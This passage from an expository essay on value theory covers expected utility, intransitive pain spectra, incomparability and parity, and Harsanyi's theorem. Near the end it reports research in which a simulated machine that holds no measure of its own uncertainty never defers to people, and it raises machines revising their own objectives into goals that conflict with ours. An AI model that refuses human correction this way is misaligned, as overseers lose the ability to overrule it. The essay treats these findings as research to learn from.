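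The axioms are open to doubt. Continuity fails if some outcomes are so terrible that no modest gain justifies even a tiny chance of them. Osborne and Rubinstein's pessimist, who judges every gamble by its worst possible outcome, also violates independence. For the pessimist, a 0.6 chance of the clinic and a 0.4 chance of the fountain is no better than the fountain for certain.

Ordinary people also violate independence. Osborne and Rubinstein report the answers of 7,932 students to two questions. The first offered a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 or a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second offered an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. The largest group, 44 per cent of the students, chose the larger prize in the first question and the certain one in the second. But each option in the first question is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option in the second, so independence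 requires the same choice both times. Only 51 per cent of the students chose this way. Osborne and Rubinstein count themselves among the rest and see nothing wrong with their choices.

The students' choices are evidence about preferences, and people can prefer the worse option, as the farmers did. A defender of independence could also say that the outcomes need fuller descriptions. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $3,000 may be worse than getting nothing after choosing between two long shots, because of the regret. If those are different outcomes, the students' choices don't violate the axiom. This reply is fair when the regret is real and affects how good the outcome is. But if defenders could redescribe the outcomes whenever a choice seemed to violate independence, no choice could count against it.

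### Do the numbers measure amounts of good?

The wall's 0.7 is a fact about gambles. Reading it as also meaning that the wall is seventy per cent of the way from the fountain to the clinic in goodness requires a further assumption. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have made it in 1738. Bernoulli saw that $100 for certain may be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing, so risking money can be bad in itself. But he did not allow that risking a person's *good* can be bad too.

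Broome finds the hypothesis unattractive on its face. Suppose the goodness of a day depends only on how many hours one spends thinking about philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two hours or none. It seems quite possible that the certain hour is better, just because it carries no risk.

The same could be true of the town. Suppose an independent measure of good gives the clinic 100 units, the wall 49 and the fountain 0, and v is one-tenth of the square root of that measure. The wall then gets 0.7, as before. It is slightly less than halfway from the fountain to the clinic in goodness, but it matches a 0.7 chance of the clinic because risk is bad. If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, the wall has 70 units and risk is neutral. The ranking of outcomes and gambles is the same in both cases. Arrow warned about the new utility scale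 for this reason. One could square all of a person's utilities and describe the person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers, and the only objection would be that this description is less convenient. Harsanyi disagreed, but Broome blames that disagreement on the double meaning of "utility".

Broome has a better argument for the hypothesis. To say that one difference in good is larger than another plausibly means that it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. If the wall is better than an even chance of the clinic or the fountain, then the possible loss, from wall to fountain, outweighs the possible gain, from wall to clinic. So perhaps the loss is the larger difference in good, as v represents it. Broome admits that this ignores the possibility that the gamble is worse because risk is bad. He finds the argument much stronger when combined with Harsanyi's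 theorem, where the same numbers are also used to weigh one person's good against another's.

According to this argument, anyone who rejects the hypothesis and gives the wall 49 units must explain what those units measure, if not the weight that the wall's advantages carry in decisions. A hedonist might say that they measure the intensity of pleasure multiplied by its duration. Without such an explanation, 49 is only a number chosen to fit the square root. But a council that only wants to know which option is better doesn't need to answer this question, because v already ranks every outcome and every gamble.

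### Can betterness go round in a circle?

All of these results assume that betterness is transitive, but people's preferences often aren't. Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare nine holiday packages in pairs, in 36 questions. Only 15 per cent of about 1,300 responses had no intransitive triples. One common inconsistency came from describing the same weekend in Paris with its features in a different order. People who notice an inconsistency like that tend to be embarrassed and change their answers. But the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have produced cases where many people, on reflection, want to keep all their answers even though they are intransitive.

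*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) gives one of Rachels's examples. Life A contains one year of excruciating agony. Life B contains two years of slightly less intense pain, life C contains four years of slightly less intense pain than B, and the pattern continues to life Z, which contains 2²⁵ years (about 33.6 million) of something like the discomfort of a hangnail. The lives are equally long and otherwise neutral. To many people, A seems better than B, because doubling the time in pain matters more than slightly easing it. For the same reason, each life seems better than the next, all the way to Z. But Z seems better than A, because no length of time with a hangnail seems as bad as a year of torture.

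No function can represent all of these judgements, because it would need v(A) > v(B) > … > v(Z) > v(A), which makes v(A) greater than itself. Using pairs or longer lists of numbers, ranked in dictionary order, does not help, because that order is transitive too. Such cycles also cause problems for choices made without numbers. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, describes a buyer who narrows seven cars down to one by comparing two at a time and discarding the loser. If A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, the buyer has no more reason to discard B for losing to A than to discard A for losing to C.

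These judgements are very widespread. Temkin has asked thousands of people whether it is better to have a pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He estimates that over 95 per cent choose the shorter one. He also asks them to compare two very long lives. One includes fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture that the person later forgets. The other includes sixteen bites a month and no torture. Over 95 per cent choose the extra bite, however long the lives are.

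Temkin used to conclude that betterness is not transitive. He now says only that transitivity conflicts with two other attractive principles, that duration can outweigh a small difference in intensity and that it cannot outweigh a huge one. He thinks one of the three must be given up but cannot decide which. One explanation he takes seriously is that how good an outcome is depends partly on what it is compared with, so duration might matter a great deal between A and B and hardly at all between A and Z. This would fundamentally undermine value functions, because they give each outcome one number whatever the alternatives.

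A function that measures how bad these lives are would have to conflict with some of our judgements about them. Suppose the intensity of pain falls in equal steps from 26 in life A to 1 in life Z. If badness is intensity multiplied by years, Z is about 1.3 million times as bad as A, which contradicts the judgement that the torture in A is worse. Multiplying intensity by d/(d + 1) instead, where d is the number of years, preserves that judgement because each extra year adds less badness than the one before.

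| Life | Years | Intensity | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 26 | 13.0 |
| B | 2 | 25 | 16.7 |
| D | 8 | 23 | 20.4 |
| E | 16 | 22 | 20.7 |
| F | 32 | 21 | 20.4 |
| Z | 33,554,432 | 1 | 1.0 |

Under this formula, Z is far better than A, and each life from B to E is worse than the one before. But F is better than E, so thirty-two years of severe pain are better than sixteen years of pain that is barely more severe. Other formulas could put the turning point elsewhere, but any formula that ranks Z above A must make some life better than the one before it.

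*The logic of "better".* Broome holds that "more F than" is transitive whatever "F" stands for, which would rule out the cycle in advance. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2023) supports this view with an invented word. If John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. It also sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but that the soup isn't better than the dessert.

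According to Nebel, Temkin grants that "better than" is, in one sense, transitive as a matter of logic, but thinks that another important normative relation need not be. However, if ordinary betterness is transitive, at least one of the judgements about the spectrum is false when "better" has its ordinary meaning, and Temkin has to show that people were using the word in another sense when they answered him. Dorr and colleagues leave his counterexamples aside, without claiming to have refuted him, because they find the evidence for transitivity far more compelling. They accept that a dispute about logic can also be a substantive dispute about value.

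*Good and bad lives.* Nebel's own argument does not rely on transitivity. Nebel adds three years of ecstasy to every life in the spectrum and supposes that this is just enough to make A neutral, neither good nor bad. Life D, with eight years of terrible pain, is still bad. E is worse than D, so E is also bad, and so on down to Z. But A seems worse than Z, so A must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that A is neutral. Someone who accepts the cycle therefore has to deny that everything worse than a bad thing is bad, or deny that any of these lives is good or bad.

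How much this argument adds depends on what "bad" means. If Broome is right that a bad thing is simply one that is worse than some standard, then Nebel's principle means that if x is worse than the standard and y is worse than x, y is worse than the standard. This again relies on transitivity, so Temkin would reject it. Nebel recognizes this problem and also derives the principle from a common theory of adjectives, on which anything tall to one degree is also tall to every lesser degree. Even so, the argument will persuade people who find it obvious that nothing worse than a bad life could be neutral, and this may include many who were willing to give up transitivity.

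*Large numbers.* A third reply is that people's judgements about the spectrum are unreliable because they can't imagine the quantities. Thirty-three million years is more than a hundred times as long as our species has existed. Someone who tries to picture that much mild discomfort probably pictures a long and tedious life, and sensibly prefers it to torture. The step-by-step judgements have a similar weakness. Temkin points out that he doesn't need to tell his audiences how long the two pains last, because the answer seems to hold in general. But people learn that rule from headaches and dental work, where twice as long means another hour or another week, and it may not hold when a faint itch lasts thirty-three million years instead of sixteen million.

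Temkin answers that similar cases arise with many people suffering at the same time, so nobody needs to live for millions of years. If the number of sufferers doubles at each step instead of the number of years, the last step involves 33.6 million people, fewer than live in Canada. This case is more realistic, but the number is no easier to imagine. The reply from large numbers also doesn't settle which judgement to drop, because it casts doubt on both the comparison of Z with A and the later steps. It doesn't weaken the first few steps, which involve one, two and four years of agony.

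Some versions of the argument also have a gap. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* describes Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve's objection that the general form is invalid. If each pain need only be "a little less intense" than the last, the reductions can keep shrinking. Intensity could fall from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, halving the distance to 50 each time without reaching it, so the chain would never arrive at a hangnail. The objection doesn't apply to Rachels's spectrum because it gets from torture to a hangnail in exactly twenty-five steps.

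With the number of steps fixed, at least one judgement must be false if betterness is transitive. Nebel tentatively suggests that the argument is an instance of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves only one. If so, one of the twenty-five steps is mistaken even though each looks right on its own, and we shouldn't expect to know which. Someone who finds even that too hard to believe could say that for some pairs of lives in the middle of the spectrum, neither is better and they are not equally good. This would break the cycle and keep betterness transitive, but betterness would no longer be complete.

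## Can every two outcomes be compared?

If we give up completeness to break Rachels's circle, we also give up any single value function. Many philosophers reject completeness for reasons unrelated to spectra of pain. Their usual example is a student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre for advice during the German occupation of France. He could leave to fight with the Free French, or stay with his elderly mother, who needed him.

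### The small-improvement argument

As Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, tells the story, the student has good estimates of how much he could do for France and how miserable his mother would be without him. He still finds neither option better. One might conclude that the two are equally good, but the small-improvement argument rules that out if its premises are true:

1. Joining the fight is not better than staying, and staying is not better than joining.
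2. Joining and contributing slightly more to the war is better than joining.
3. Joining and contributing slightly more is not better than staying.
4. If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than joining would be better than staying.
5. So joining and staying are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

The fourth step follows from transitivity. If two options are equally good, any improvement to one, however small, makes it better than the other. An extra ten dollars a year would therefore decide between two otherwise identical job offers. But one more sabotaged train would not decide the student's choice.

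*Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2021) traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who applied it to preferences in 1974. Joseph Raz later applied it to value. Raz's version is the relevant one for a value function, because a student with no preference might just have missed that one option is better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang's version, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), does not depend on judging any particular pair. Chang assumes that one dollar of salary cannot turn a legal career from worse than a philosophical one into better. With enough extra pay the legal career is better, and with enough taken away it is worse, so at some salary in between it is neither. Suppose the two careers are equally good at that salary. Then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, which contradicts the assumption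 that one dollar cannot make that difference. The careers therefore can't be equally good either.

### Values without a common measure

Isaiah Berlin argued that human goals are many, that they conflict, and that they have no common measure. It is easy to infer that options serving different goals cannot be ranked. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, separates these ideas. Two options are incommensurable if no single scale of units measures both precisely, and incomparable if nobody could compare them, however much they knew. (Wang uses "incommensurable" for options of which neither is better and which are not equally good.)

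Outcomes can be comparable even when the values they involve are incommensurable. The council that put safety first and used comfort only to break ties had no exchange rate between them, but it could rank any two outcomes. Options are also easy to rank when one offers a great deal of one value and the other offers very little of another, as in Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

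The distinction matters in policy. Chang mentions legal theorists who argue that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong way to value body parts, pristine beaches or love, because money cannot measure their merits. She replies that weighing costs against benefits requires them to be comparable, but does not require a precise common unit. Berlin could therefore be right that values are plural even if every pair of options can be ranked. Showing that some options cannot be ranked takes a further argument, such as the small-improvement argument.

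### Ignorance, incomparability and parity

Raz concludes that options like the student's are incomparable. Others, including the philosopher Donald Regan, think that either one option is better or the two are equally good, but we don't know which. Ignorance would explain why a small improvement to one option doesn't settle which is better. If I can't tell which of two sealed jars holds more coins, I still can't tell after someone drops another coin into one of them.

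Chang answers with a case about your own taste, where it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. You taste a pungent coffee and a fragrant tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Chang admits that a sceptic could accept this and still blame ignorance in comparisons of careers or justice, so she adds a case in which an appointments committee has studied two philosophers' work exhaustively and judges that neither shows more talent. This second case is weaker, because the committee would probably reach the same verdict if one candidate were more talented by less than it could detect, and a small improvement wouldn't change that verdict.

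Chang accepts the conclusion of the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows two things to be incomparable. She thinks "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth way two things can compare, which she calls being *on a par*. Someone who had only the ideas of better and worse would wrongly call two equally good things incomparable, and philosophers who recognise only three relations may be making a similar mistake.

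Chang's argument for parity concerns creativity. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, and ends with a very bad one, Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang then claims that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Applied to each step back up the line, this claim implies that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative, less creative or equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

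Chang recognises that the principle about small changes has exceptions. Suppose nobody can weigh one person's wellbeing against another's, so an outcome counts as better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If two people's wellbeing levels are (10, 9) in one outcome and (9, 10) in another, the outcomes are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so one small change has made the outcomes comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where we can balance the relevant considerations against each other. But someone who believes in incomparability may doubt that we can balance Mozart's gifts against Michelangelo's, and the argument gives them no reason to think we can.

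The difference between incomparability and parity matters because Chang holds that nobody can justify choosing one option over another unless the two are comparable. If the student's options are incomparable, reason cannot guide his choice, but if they are on a par, it may. Her argument for parity leaves open how it would do so.

### Vagueness

Broome thinks hard comparisons are hard because "better than" is vague, like "bald". A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and one more hair won't change that. Similarly, joining may be neither clearly better than staying nor clearly not better, and a small improvement to either option leaves the case unclear.

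Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Versions of joining can be ordered from useless to decisive, so that staying is better than those at one end and worse than those at the other. The versions in the middle might be incomparable with staying, with a vague boundary between them and the versions better than staying. For a version on that boundary, it would be false that staying is better, but not false that the version is better. Broome holds that this imbalance is enough to make the version better, which means it would not be a borderline case. So either the boundary is sharp, which is hard to believe, or no versions are incomparable with staying and the whole middle region is vague.

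Dorr and colleagues also favour vagueness, but reject this argument for it. In their counterexample, sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is not yet clear whether the crown is part of the statue. It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, but not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. Broome's principle then implies that the statue is heavier, and so that at least some of the crown is already part of it, which was supposed to be unclear.

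Chang's main objection to the vagueness diagnosis is that a coin toss can settle a borderline case of a vague term but is the wrong way to settle a hard comparison. If Jack has to classify Herbert, who is borderline bald, as "bald" or "not bald", he can toss a coin. If Jill classifies Herbert the other way, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if they differ over whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, each can give arguments, and a coin toss would be inappropriate. It would be even more inappropriate for deciding whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness.

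Dorr and colleagues reply with a series of careers that alternates between two kinds and runs from poor to excellent. Each career seems neither better nor worse than the next. The good careers must begin somewhere, but for any two neighbours it is hard to believe that one is good and the other isn't. This is a standard sign of vagueness. Yet a dispute about where the good careers begin seems just as substantive as a dispute about which of two neighbours is better. Real disagreement is therefore compatible with vagueness, at least when the words are evaluative. Chang anticipated that someone might propose a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases are open to argument, and said that they would have to explain it. That seems fair, because the usual accounts of vagueness are modelled on words like "bald".

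### The case from ordinary speech

Dorr and colleagues also give a positive argument for completeness. They claim that every comparative in ordinary language obeys a principle they call Comparability: if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then either x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The opening condition excludes things to which the adjective doesn't apply. For example, the square root of two is not as tall as anything, including itself. With "good" in place of "F", the principle implies that betterness is complete.

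Their evidence consists of inferences that sound valid:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better.
- Algebra is no more difficult than geometry, so geometry is at least as difficult as algebra.
- Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, so Kara is healthier than Sam.
- Parmesan is one of the best cheeses and Grana Padano isn't, so Parmesan is better.

If Taylor's and Kyle's papers were incomparable, Taylor's would not be as good as Kyle's, but Kyle's would not be better. The inference from "Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better" would then be invalid, although hardly anyone hears it as invalid.

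Defenders of incomparability could say that people who use a comparative take for granted that the things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with "if" sentences, which normally preserve what a speaker takes for granted. "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A minus" sounds fine from someone who doesn't know whether the papers can be compared.

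The inference about Kara and Sam provides the strongest argument against incomparability. Raz's example is a choice between careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer. If the small-improvement argument works for this choice, then for any two clarinet careers whose pay differs by ten dollars a year, some legal career should be incomparable with both. Suppose the better-paid clarinet career is good and the other is not. If the legal career is good, it must be better than the worse-paid clarinet career. If it is not good, the better-paid clarinet career must be better than it. Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of the clarinet careers, so it can't be incomparable with both. Two clarinet careers ten dollars apart must therefore both be good or both fail to be good. Repeating this step implies that all clarinet careers are good or none are, which is absurd.

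A defender of incomparability has a principled reason to reject this inference. If a good career is one that is better than some standard, as Broome's account of goodness suggests, the legal career could be incomparable with the standard. It would then not be good, but it needn't be worse than a career that is. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejected this pattern of inference for "good" in 2020 because, together with his other assumptions about value, it rules out incomparability. Anyone who rejects the pattern has to explain why it sounds so compelling. Perhaps we hear "not good" as "worse than the standard". But Dorr and colleagues point out that the inference still sounds valid when the wording rules out that reading, as in "If Cassidy is very happy and Riley is happy but not very happy, then Cassidy is happier."

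They answer the small-improvement argument by saying that people assert its premises loosely. We may say that a balding man isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either, meaning that he is not definitely one or the other. Likewise, "joining is not better than staying" may mean only that it is not *definitely* better. Read this way, the premises are true but don't rule out that one option is better. The wording of the philosophers who defend incomparability supports this reading. Derek Parfit, for example, says that there are "no precise truths" about which of two very different pains is worse.

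People also call things equally good when they mean only that they are roughly equal, so a slight improvement to one wouldn't change the judgment. A hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be pedantic to object that one of them could have taught an extra class. Similarly, someone might treat joining and staying as roughly equal in the first premise, then switch in the second to a finer standard by which a tiny improvement counts.

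In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr and colleagues apply the principle to preference. To prefer tea to coffee, they argue, is to like tea more than coffee, and "likes more" is a comparative. It follows that anyone who has any preferences about each of two things either prefers one of them or is indifferent. This includes the student, even if he cannot tell which is true of him. Dorr and colleagues think that people who don't know what they prefer mistakenly conclude that they have no preference. This is a strong conclusion to draw from the way people speak. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that real preferences are complete, and the economist Robert Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Some readers will think that the student's case is better evidence against Comparability than the inferences are for it.

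### Replacing one function with several

If betterness is transitive but incomplete, a set of functions can represent it, though no single function can. A is at least as good as B when every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B. If one function gives A the higher number and another gives B the higher number, neither is at least as good as the other.

For any such ranking, even an incomplete one, there is a set of value functions such that x is at least as good as y exactly when every function scores x at least as high as y. To construct it, take for each outcome z the function that gives 1 to every outcome at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as any z that y is at least as good as, so no function scores x below y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y gives y a 1 and x a 0.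 The same construction works for the safety-first ranking, which is complete but can't be represented by a single value function.

In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that does not require every two gambles to be comparable. If a ranking of gambles is transitive and satisfies independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high on every function in the set.

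Two functions are enough to represent the student's case. Suppose we give each option one score for how much it benefits France and another for how much it benefits his mother. The function v₁ adds the two scores, and v₂ adds them but counts the mother's score twice.

| Option | France | Mother | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 20 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Join | 80 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Join and contribute slightly more | 82 | 10 | 92 | 102 |

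Both functions rank the improved version of joining above the original. But one ranks staying above both versions and the other ranks it below both, so the small improvement doesn't settle the choice. A larger change could. If joining did more than 120 points of good for France, both functions would rank it above staying, and if it did less than 70, both would rank it below.

The set shows where the functions rank options differently, but not what the difference means. If it means incomparability, a change of one or two points near 70 can take joining from worse than staying to incomparable with it, which Chang's principle forbids. Chang could instead say that the difference means parity. Someone who favours vagueness can treat v₁ and v₂ as two acceptable ways of making "better" precise. On each, one option is at least as good as the other, so it is true that the two are comparable, although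 neither is definitely better. The set of functions is therefore compatible with comparability.

Wlodek Rabinowicz interprets each ranking in the set as one that a person could permissibly have. His model builds on the fitting-attitude analysis of "better". Joining is better than staying if everyone is required to prefer it, and the two are equally good if everyone is required to be indifferent. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Wang reports that Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings.

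Dorr and colleagues object that this model breaks the link between "at least as good" and "better". Suppose that some permissible rankings put x above y and the rest rank them equally. Everyone is then required either to prefer x or to be indifferent, so x is at least as good as y, and y is not at least as good as x. That should make x better, but on this model x is better only if everyone is required to prefer it, and here indifference is also permissible. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this. He could instead count x as better whenever no permissible ranking puts it lower and at least one puts it higher, but then it would sometimes be permissible to be indifferent between a better thing and a worse one.

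### Hard choices for machines

Wang argues that machines built as optimisers cannot recognise a hard choice. The planning software in a self-driving car typically scores each possible path by adding up weighted terms for factors such as safety, comfort and progress, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by testing. For any two paths, such a system always finds that one is better or that they are equal, because using a single score assumes completeness.

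Another method discards an option only if some alternative is better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. Wang cites a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers, discarded the ones that failed this test and left policymakers to choose among the rest. But the method can keep two options even when one is obviously better, as with the Holocaust and the cake, or when they are exactly equal. The fact that both options remain therefore doesn't show that the choice between them is hard.

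Wang suggests a remedy that resembles the table above. A machine could have several reward functions with slightly different weights and treat a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. This would pass the small-improvement test, because the functions would often still rank the options differently after one option was slightly improved. If the remedy works, the difficulty lies in using one function, and an optimiser with several could avoid it. But someone would still have to decide which weights are permissible. The machine would treat nearly every choice as hard if the range were too wide, and would miss cases like the student's if it were too narrow.

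Language models can readily say that a choice is hard, so they need separate treatment. Wang replies that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of a chooser and won't take the holiday itself. This reply is less convincing when the model also books the flights. Wang's stronger argument is that behavioural studies of these models either assume complete preferences or look for conflicts between principles, which can occur whether or not the options are comparable.

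Recognising a hard choice does not resolve it. Wang holds that the student resolves his choice only if he comes to prefer one option through deliberation and thereby changes what he cares about. Tossing a coin would select an option without resolving the choice. Wang argues that current machines can't resolve hard choices because, even when they modify their own rewards, they follow procedures that people designed for human purposes. But the people who raise a child also shape how that child will deliberate, often on purpose, so having a designer does not by itself show that a machine's deliberation isn't real. Wang also doubts that we should want machines to revise their own objectives, since they might end up with goals that conflict with ours.

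Incomparable options also cause trouble when machines learn from people's choices. Developers of language models often show a person two answers, ask which is better and train a reward model on the choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently on different occasions. Suppose the student, pressed for an answer, averages the two functions in the table, with weight w on v₁ and 1 − w on v₂. Joining gets 100 − 10w and staying gets 140 − 60w, so he picks joining if w is above 0.8 and staying if it is below. If w moves from 0.7 to 0.9 overnight, his answer reverses. A machine that models him with one fixed function will treat the reversal as a mistake.

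A machine that mistakes incomparability for error may be less likely to let people overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues model a machine that can act, do nothing or defer to a person. If the person is rational and consulting her has no drawback, the machine never does worse by deferring. If the person makes errors and the machine is certain what she wants, deferring is never the best option. In 1,000 simulations, a machine that kept no measure of its own uncertainty never deferred.

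Their remedy is to let people decline to pick a single option and to have the machine learn several functions. In one demonstration, they gave a simulated person two hidden functions. From a record of 100 of that person's choices, a program recovered functions that lead to the same choices. Real people are harder to learn from. Wang doubts that most could reliably tell incomparable options from equal ones, or from options they are unsure about. An interviewer could slightly improve one option and ask again. That would break a tie, but a person might still decline to pick one, either because the options are incomparable or because they don't know which is better.

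## Can one ranking combine the good of many people?

The clinic is better for people who are ill, and the flood wall is better for people who live by the river. Suppose that any two outcomes or gambles can be compared by how good they are for a given person, so that one function ranks them all for Ann, another for Bob, and so on. The council still has to combine these functions to rank the outcomes for the whole town.

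### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for adding them up. Greaves states the assumptions in terms of betterness instead of preference:

1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
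3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is a Pareto principle, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

Given these assumptions, outcomes can be scored for each person so that one gamble is better overall exactly when its expected total score is higher. The addition comes from the probabilities, not from any assumption about adding one person's good to another's, as a small example shows.

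Ann is ill and Bob lives by the river. The three outcomes are the clinic, the wall and the library, and each person's score is 0 if someone steals the money. The clinic helps only Ann and the wall helps only Bob, so let Ann's score for the clinic and Bob's score for the wall both be 1. For Ann, the library is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of the clinic and a 0.4 chance of the theft. For Bob, it is exactly as good as a 0.5 chance of the wall and a 0.5 chance of the theft.

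One gamble gives an even chance of the library or the theft. Another gives a 0.3 chance of the clinic, a 0.25 chance of the wall and a 0.45 chance of the theft. Both are worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.25 to Bob, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. If G is the overall value function and G(theft) = 0, then 0.5 G(library) = 0.3 G(clinic) + 0.25 G(wall). Doubling both sides gives G(library) = 0.6 G(clinic) + 0.5 G(wall). The library's overall value is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's score, 0.6, and Bob's score, 0.5, with weights G(clinic) and G(wall).

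| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Overall, weights 10 and 10 | Overall, weights 10 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Flood wall | 0 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Library | 0.6 | 0.5 | 11 | 8 |

The best project depends on the weights, which the theorem does not fix. To choose them, the council has to compare what the clinic does for Ann with what the wall does for Bob. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, remove the weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. Each person's score is then the same function of their wellbeing.

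The theorem also assumes that everyone evaluates gambles using the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it does not extend to cases where the probabilities are not given and people may disagree about them. In Broome's valley, for example, deferring to the farmers' unanimous preferences would mean rejecting the works that prevent the flood.

### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's theorem leaves no room for fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. It is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, so if a coin toss decides, the result will be equally good whichever way the coin lands. Harsanyi's assumptions therefore imply that tossing a coin is no better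 than simply giving the kidney to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

Broome replies that fairness should be counted as part of the outcomes. Losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance, just as getting something honestly differs from getting it dishonestly. Suppose the kidney is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and being passed over without a chance lowers the other patient's good by 1. The total is then 10 with the toss and 9 if the kidney is given to one patient without it, so the sum favors the toss, as Diamond wanted.

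Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but doubt that it settles how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether one can do so without contradiction. The axioms apply to every gamble over the outcomes, including one that is certain to result in the first patient winning a fair toss. But a toss that someone is certain to win isn't fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend using combinations that never arise in practice, on the ground that ethics can consider whatever is logically possible, but a fair toss with a guaranteed winner is logically impossible.

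Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat chances as goods in their own right. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 6 to each patient, tossing a coin is worth 12 in total, while giving the kidney directly to one patient is worth 10. The total is still the sum of each person's good, but each person's good no longer satisfies the axioms, since a 50% chance of something worth 10 is now worth 6 instead of 5.

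### Do the scores measure wellbeing?

The scores in Harsanyi's theorem come from people's preferences between gambles. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these scores need not measure how well off people are, in which case adding them is not utilitarianism. Suppose each person's score is the square root of their wellbeing. Two people's scores add up to about 4.5 if they have 5 units of wellbeing each, but only about 3.2 if one has 10 and the other has none. Total wellbeing is 10 in both cases, yet the sum of scores ranks the equal outcome higher. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen thought that even the more informative of Harsanyi's results was "primarily a representation theorem".

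The objection is correct, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem still links the right attitude to risk within a life with the right attitude to inequality between lives. With square-root scores, 5 units of wellbeing for certain are better for a person than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Someone who accepts that ranking must give priority to the worse off, while someone who thinks the two options are equally good must be a utilitarian. Bernoulli's hypothesis, on which risk to a person's good is neutral, would therefore complete the argument for utilitarianism.

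Greaves replies that Sen's question may have had no answer before decision theory supplied one. In a comparison Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take from Greaves, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. If "twice as well off" had no settled meaning either, Harsanyi was free to define it using gambles. Utilitarianism in that sense is then true if his assumptions are. Sen, however, thought he could tell the size of a gain in wellbeing by introspection.

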